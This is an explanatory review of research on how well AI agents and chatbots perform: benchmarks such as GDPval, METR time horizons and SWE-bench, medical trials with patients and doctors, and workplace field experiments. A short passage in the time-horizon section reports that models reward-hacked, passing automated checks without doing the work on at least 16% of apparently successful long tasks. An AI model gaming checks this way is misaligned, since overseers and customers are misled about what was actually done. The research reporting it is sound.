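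When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example for insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about six in ten comparisons, so it gave one or two catastrophic answers per hundred tasks. That rate may be tolerable for slide decks if somebody reads them first, but a clinic would need a much lower one.

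Reading the answers first takes up much of the time that the model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the model once, checks the answer and redoes the whole task if the answer isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time to review its answer, $H$ is the time the expert would take alone and $w$ is the share of answers that the expert keeps. On average the experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an answer. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the experts. With $w$ at 39%, however, the total comes to 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%.

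If the expert could keep 85% of the answers, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, a saving of 57%. If the expert still spent 109 minutes checking each answer, even a model that never failed would save only 72%. These figures understate the savings a little, because a manager would often review a person's work too, and an expert could usually repair a flawed answer faster than redo the task.

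Models can do better when they check their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues added a general instruction telling GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did inspect its work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors also fell, but only from 86% to 64%.

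### How long a task can be

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

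To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time $t$. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

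The horizon is much shorter when the model has to succeed more often. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models from that February and March had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR thought the horizons for unreleased models inside AI companies were probably at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%.

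The public figures imply a $\beta$ of about two thirds. At that value, the curve predicts 31% success on a task that takes a person 40 hours. If the curve held up to 99% success, the 99% horizon would be less than a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models can now do most of those tasks, so few hard ones are left to measure them with. METR's published updates end in May 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the horizons of current models are probably longer, but nobody has measured well how much longer.

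According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In such cases, a model may pass the automated check without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. A retailer that pays for each complaint an agent marks as resolved will probably find that some of them were not resolved.

METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or an outside contractor, because the tasks have clear goals and need no background knowledge. An experienced employee who knows the project would often finish sooner, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace a day and a half of an employee's work.

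Outside software, how long a task takes a person may not be a good guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. On GDPval, success did fall as tasks got longer, possibly because its tasks are more alike, so length accounts for more of the differences in difficulty.

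### Code that passes the tests

Automatic marking can be too generous even in programming, where it works best. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test made of 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent writes a change to fix each problem, and a program marks it by running the project's tests. In real life, a maintainer then decides whether to accept the change.

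METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked how often maintainers' judgments matched the test results. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which were which. The AI changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

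The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much their decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

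Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or failed to solve the original problem. These failures are more worrying because the tests missed them. Code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5's was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and being accepted makes it a little less surprising that AI slowed down open-source developers in its early-2025 experiment.

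The agents had only one attempt and got no comments from the maintainers, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. A team that uses an agent should still plan for a round or two of review.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so other valid solutions may fail. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems where its maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, so in its sample the tests' errors mostly favoured the models.

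### Which work agents finish dependably

Current agents are most dependable when somebody has specified the task fully and the agent can check the result. Coding in a project with good tests meets both conditions, and Fable 5.1, for example, succeeded on 92% of the Rails tasks. Customer service with fixed procedures also seems to suit them. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on a simulated help desk for a telephone company. At that rate, an agent would handle eight independent cases in a row correctly about 85% of the time, though real customers may be less cooperative than simulated ones.

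Reports, spreadsheets and slides made from complete instructions are slightly less safe, but worth having if an expert reviews them. Even in 2025, agents sometimes matched professionals at separating vocals from music, making logos and writing code for interactive charts.

The models are much less dependable at work that runs across several business systems. On AutomationBench, a test of such workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Anthropic's table. Both scores are far above the 18.1% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, but a retailer couldn't leave a process unattended if it went wrong about half the time.

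Agents also have trouble with work that someone has to judge by eye or ear, such as architecture, product design and animation. In July, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were still crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept it as finished. Fable 5.2 has since more than doubled Fable 5's overall score, so it may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

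There is less evidence about jobs in which the client works out what they want along the way. The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents all give the agent a single prompt and accept a single submission, so none measures how well an agent handles a client who changes the brief halfway through.

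## Do people get from a model what the model can do alone?

In tests such as GDPval, an expert writes the instructions and another expert judges the answer. An ordinary user has to do both jobs. A customer might tell the retailer's chatbot only that "the lamp is no good" and leave out that it also arrived late. The customer may then misread the reply or ignore good advice. So a model can do very well on a test and still be little help to the people who use it.

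Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a person's answer with one that several doctors have agreed on.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario, such as being a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

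The team gave three groups a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). A fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high.

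The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and someone who is really ill has more reason to describe their symptoms carefully. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so they had few chances to match.

### Where the conversations lost information

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition ever came up in each conversation.

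| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone (%) | Named one in conversation with a participant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to get the facts from a participant. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

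The first loss happened partly because people left things out. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the case. In another scenario, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the person told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The missing detail may explain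 the bad advice.

The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A user's opinions can also distort the model's answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, with variations. If a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. In 52% of emergencies, the product recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. No real users took part, so poor communication by patients can't explain these errors.

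Ordinary tests don't reveal much of this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios from the ones people did well on. This is a reason for caution about results from simulated patients, including those for MAI-DxO.

### Doctors with a chatbot

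The first well-known trial with doctors was discouraging, even though doctors know which symptoms matter and might be expected to do better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. All could use their normal references, and half also had GPT-4. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their proposed next steps.

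The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians probably got less out of GPT-4 than the researchers did, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts and only 8 of the 50 physicians used a language model every week.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians, but controlled how they worked with the model. A facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, so they couldn't leave anything out. The customised GPT-4 then gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's summary),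 which wasn't significantly higher than either group that used it. The model was still GPT-4, so much of the improvement over the earlier trial probably came from how the physicians used it.

Training may also help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians first took a course on AI, so it shows the benefit of access to a model for trained physicians but not how much the training added. Physicians with a model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it.

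The most informative recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, difficult cases with no multiple-choice options. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated in advance, and could then change their answer. They didn't have to write a prompt, so any shortfall from GPT-5's own accuracy came from how they used the suggestion.

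| Trial | Doctors without the model (%) | Doctors with the model (%) | Model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82–85 | 87 |
| Pakistan | 42.6 | 71.4 | about 83 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

The first three rows show scores for the whole chain of reasoning, and the last shows how often the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one. With GPT-5, the doctors closed about half the gap between their unaided performance and the model's.

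In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Wrong suggestions rarely misled doctors, and only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after one. If these doctors had trusted GPT-5 more, they would have scored higher on this test.

Trusting a model more isn't always safe. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, which compared physicians given flawed advice with physicians given error-free advice. Sánchez (2026) reviews the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports that wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. Doctors need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, which is harder than trusting it more or less.

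A person and a model together sometimes do better than the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model diagnosed more accurately than both the model alone and students without it. But this seems unusual when the model is stronger than the person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which measured differences in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). The pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better. Most of these experiments used older systems that sort things into categories, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

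### Real patients in Kenya

Studies using written cases can't measure whether patients recover sooner. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a field experiment with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. For about half of them, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and offered advice without being asked.

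Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is possible, but the trial didn't establish one. Clinicians in the AI group wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

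Experts reviewed 1,000 cases where the system had raised a serious alert. They judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 and ignored it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. GPT-4o had direct access to the notes, so poor prompting can't explain why so much sound advice had little effect.

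### Beginners in a laboratory

Advice may be even harder to use when the job involves manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

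Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core set of biology tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

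Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, and people without them increasingly thought a model would have helped.

Novices gained much more from models on biology tasks done at a computer, where the model's text can be the finished answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

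### Whether better models will ask for what they need

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, which already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. Greater medical knowledge could therefore have closed little of the gap between what the models did alone and what people got from them. This weakens a common reply to the trial, that newer models are much better. An OpenAI spokesperson made that point in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), citing internal data that many new models make fewer common mistakes with health questions.

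Models had more room to improve at choosing the level of care, but progress has been slow. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The most accurate was o1-mini, from 2024, at 74%. The study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.

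A more promising change would be for models to ask more questions. Doctors depend on questioning patients to make diagnoses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading a referral letter and questioning the patient, but before examining them or ordering tests. That diagnosis agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 patients.

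*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot, built by Google researchers, that asks for context before it answers. People rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, but these ratings don't show that they made better decisions. Google has also had a chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors followed every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six. Nobody compared the chatbot with another way of taking histories, so the study shows that a model can do the job under supervision, but not how well.

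Models still seem to be worse interviewers than clinicians. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a set of simulated psychiatric interviews, the best models matched or beat human experts on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. But the experts gathered information more efficiently and scored 4.25 for interviewing, compared with 3.72 for the best model.

Outside medicine, *RealCLI* (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands while a user reveals the task bit by bit. Some models did worse than when they worked without a user. Those that asked for clarification and used the corrections did better, with gains of up to 15.7% for Qwen3.8 Max, but current models don't do this reliably. The highest average score was only 49.2%, from Claude Opus 5.

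### Whether users learn

Some people get more out of a model than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared people's answers with and without AI and found that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could answer, which suggests a general skill at working with AI. These differences don't show that people learn the skill through practice.

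The trials provide little evidence that experience alone enables people to get from a model what it can do by itself. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference between frequent and infrequent users. Eight weeks of practice in the laboratory didn't give the novices in Hong's study a significant advantage either.

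Better questions and more practice should help people give the model the facts it needs. They may help less when people don't use the model's correct advice, which remained a large problem with GPT-5. A retailer can avoid this second problem by letting an AI agent issue refunds itself, but then nobody is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

### A trial that would settle it

The most useful test would repeat the Oxford trial with a current model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and with people who have just developed real symptoms. Each person would see a doctor the same day, so bad advice would do little harm and researchers could judge the answers against the doctor's diagnosis. One group would use their normal sources without a chatbot, a second would use the model as supplied, and a third would use the same model with instructions to interview them first and finish with one clear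 recommendation. Researchers would also give the model the doctor's full notes to see how well it does when no facts are missing. To test whether people improve with practice, half of the chatbot users could practise for a month beforehand.

Such a trial needn't be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

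people. Detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in choosing the right level of care would take about 390 people per group. Finding out whether patients recover more often would take far more. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% would need almost 11,000 patients per group, more than twice as many as in Kenya.

If people using the interviewing model did almost as well as the model does with the doctor's notes, the gap in the Oxford trial would look like a flaw in older chatbots. If the conversations included the right advice and people still didn't act on it, a better model alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

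## What field experiments found in offices, customer service and retail

Most of the doctors and patients who have tried chatbots in trials worked through written cases they were given. Office workers have to decide which tasks to use a model for, and they also have to deal with colleagues, customers and company rules. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes the common view that laboratory experiments are better at isolating why a tool has an effect, while field experiments are better at showing how people behave at work. The two kinds of experiment have produced very different numbers.

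### Experiments on assigned tasks

Many early headlines about AI and productivity came from experiments in which the researchers chose the task. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. The participants included marketers, grant writers and data analysts, according to MIT News. People with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The gap between stronger and weaker workers also narrowed. Two weeks later, the people who had tried ChatGPT were twice as likely to report using it in their real jobs, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

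The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, on an exercise in developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The researchers chose a second exercise, on brand strategy, to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Interview notes contained subtle clues that changed how to read the figures in a spreadsheet. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues, and the consultants tended to trust it. Those who had also received a short lesson on prompting did worst, at 60%. The lesson may have made them more trusting without making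 them better at spotting errors. The exercise doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems, and a current model might well solve this one.

A later trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble used more realistic work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 professionals who spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units, knowing that the best proposals would go to the unit's leaders. They worked alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 got an hour's training and a list of recommended prompts. Experts graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

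Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with GPT-4 did about as well as two people without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 puts a typical person with AI ahead of about 64% of people working alone without it. The benefit of giving AI to a pair was less certain, because the difference between pairs with and without it could easily be chance.

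The AI also made proposals much longer, and graders may have rewarded some of that length. But it did seem to widen people's range. Without it, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but both groups wrote more balanced proposals when they used it. The trial didn't follow the ideas past the proposal stage, which is only the first step towards a product.

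### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents over months of their ordinary work. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions for a large American business software company. An AI assistant used the text of each chat to suggest replies and links to the company's technical documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 on a base of 1.97.

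The assistant in this study was a fine-tuned GPT model, although people often cite the study as evidence about off-the-shelf models. The supplier fine-tuned it on a large set of conversations between customers and agents, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier also marked the chats of agents whom the company considered top performers, so that the model would learn from them. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy and gave suitable technical documents. When the system had too little training data for a situation, it made no suggestion.

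The 15% gain is thus the combined effect of a GPT model, task-specific fine-tuning and scaffolding. Nobody tested how much the agents would have gained from the model without fine-tuning. The model was also very old by today's standards, because most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, well before ChatGPT.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already better than average, resolving 2.0 problems per hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences to account for this. The gain was 24% when they adjusted only for time and location, and 15% when they also adjusted for each agent's usual performance and growing experience. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 people, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group, so they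 compared 22 of the pilot's AI users with other colleagues and found gains of a similar size.

Most of the improvement came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and saw small declines in quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The wording of weaker agents' messages also moved closer to that of stronger agents. These results make sense if the model was passing on the habits of the best agents, who already worked that way.

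Agents also seem to have learned something lasting. During outages, when the software made no suggestions, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. This is better evidence of learning than the medical trials provided, perhaps because support agents see many similar problems every day.

### A similar assistant at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a comparable tool in a large randomised trial. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave it to about half of 5,940 support agents on its shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant used Alibaba's own Qwen models, which the company had fine-tuned for Taobao's customer service. It suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

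The effects were much smaller. Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues note that company rules determined which solutions agents could offer, and the assistant didn't change those rules. Similarly, a retailer's assistant that identifies a broken lamp immediately doesn't help much if the agent still has to wait for someone to approve the refund.

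The assistant also had less room to improve the work at Taobao. Chats there lasted less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures, while the software company's lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing a technical fault. Taobao's agents could already search a library of ready-made replies, and they used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

In a study by Ni and colleagues, access to the assistant apparently raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. They suggest that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines, since these agents spent longer in other customers' chats and replied more slowly.

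But these figures may partly reflect regression to the mean. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month have often been unlucky, and they tend to do better the next month with or without a new tool. Among the lowest-rated agents with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. If the assistant's effect was 0.81, similar agents without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising. The highest-rated agents with the assistant lost 0.16 points, so an effect of −0.28 implies that similar agents without it improved by about 0.12 after an unusually good month. The overall averages don't have this problem, because the tool was assigned at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem in their data and found that output rose at every level of skill.

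### Access to an office assistant, and use of it

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the widest trial of an office assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. It can summarise a long email thread, draft a reply or report what people said in a meeting. It can also search any company email, chat or document that the worker is allowed to see, according to the companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). It is therefore much closer to an off-the-shelf model with scaffolding than the customer service assistants were.

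Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, and the estimated saving for regular users was 3.6 hours, or 31%. A shorter summary by Dillon and colleagues on Microsoft's website gives slightly different figures, with 6,000 workers and savings of 1.4 hours for everyone with access and 3 hours for users.

The two estimates differ because many people who had Copilot hardly used it. One in ten never opened it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The saving of 1.3 hours is the average over all of them, including those who saved nothing, and is called the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the saving for regular users, whom they defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers in effect calculated

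$$\text{effect on regular users} = \frac{\text{effect of offering access}}{\text{increase in the share of regular users}}$$

The published figures imply that offering access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, since 1.29 divided by 0.36 is about 3.6. Every 100 workers with access saved a total of 129 hours a week, and the formula divides that total among 36 people. The website's figures work the same way, but 1.4 divided by 3 implies a share of about 47%, so they probably include more people as users.

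The formula is correct only if occasional users saved no time. If 40 of the 100 workers were occasional users who each saved half an hour, they would account for 20 of the 129 hours, and the saving for each regular user would fall to about 3 hours.

People who use a tool usually differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. At Alibaba, agents with lower ratings used the assistant more, so this comparison could have made it look harmful. Both methods in the table avoid this problem by relying on the random offer of access.

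| Trial | What changed | Effect on everyone offered the tool | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weekly hours on email | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Alibaba | Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Alibaba | Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Alibaba | Customer rating (points out of five) | +0.04 | +0.18 |

The 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week, is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to buy Copilot for all its staff, and the 3.6 hours is better for someone who already expects to use it regularly. Neither figure shows what would happen if a firm made everyone use Copilot, because people who avoid a tool may have jobs in which it doesn't help.

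Use varied widely between firms. At one firm, workers used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or how they had worked before. Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe why, though they suggest that training and management may matter.

Workers didn't spend less time in meetings, even though that was where they used Copilot most. People can change their own email habits, but they need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and the typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Regular users did gain almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. It is less clear how they used this time. They didn't complete significantly more documents as main author, though documents they wrote with colleagues seemed to get finished sooner.

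Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. But the study measured time from software logs, which are more trustworthy than people's own guesses about how much time they save. The logs can't measure the quality of the emails.

Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* summarises a smaller trial, in which Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams got an assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, meaning they collaborated and exchanged knowledge with more colleagues. One might have expected people to ask each other less once they had an assistant that knew the company's documents. However,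 more contact doesn't necessarily mean more output, and because the firm assigned the tool by team, the trial compares 42 teams rather than 316 independent people.

### Seven uses in one online shop

In customer service and office work, the model helped employees. Retailers can also show customers its output directly and measure whether they buy more. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on seven uses of AI at a large international shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. The same technical team built all seven, so differences in the results are less likely to come from differences in engineering quality.

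| Use of AI | What the control group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Standard messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%, possibly by chance |
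| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | Sales down 4.5%, possibly by chance |
| Contesting payment disputes | Sellers and a few outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating support chats | Agents writing in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The last two results come from the company's own analysis, which didn't report whether they could be due to chance.

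The size of the effect depended largely on what the AI replaced. The chatbot for shoppers produced the largest gain, 16.3%, but it was compared with no help at all. In a separate comparison it did about as well as human agents, so the gain came mostly from offering a service that the company had considered too expensive to staff. The 16.3% estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 5% to 28%. A chatbot that passed some customers on to people led to 11.5% more sales than people alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

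Search and product descriptions already worked reasonably well, so there was less to gain. The notifications probably had a larger effect than the table shows, because only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received AI-written messages. If those customers were chosen at random, the effect on them was about 4%. The share of customers who bought something also rose by a statistically significant 3%.

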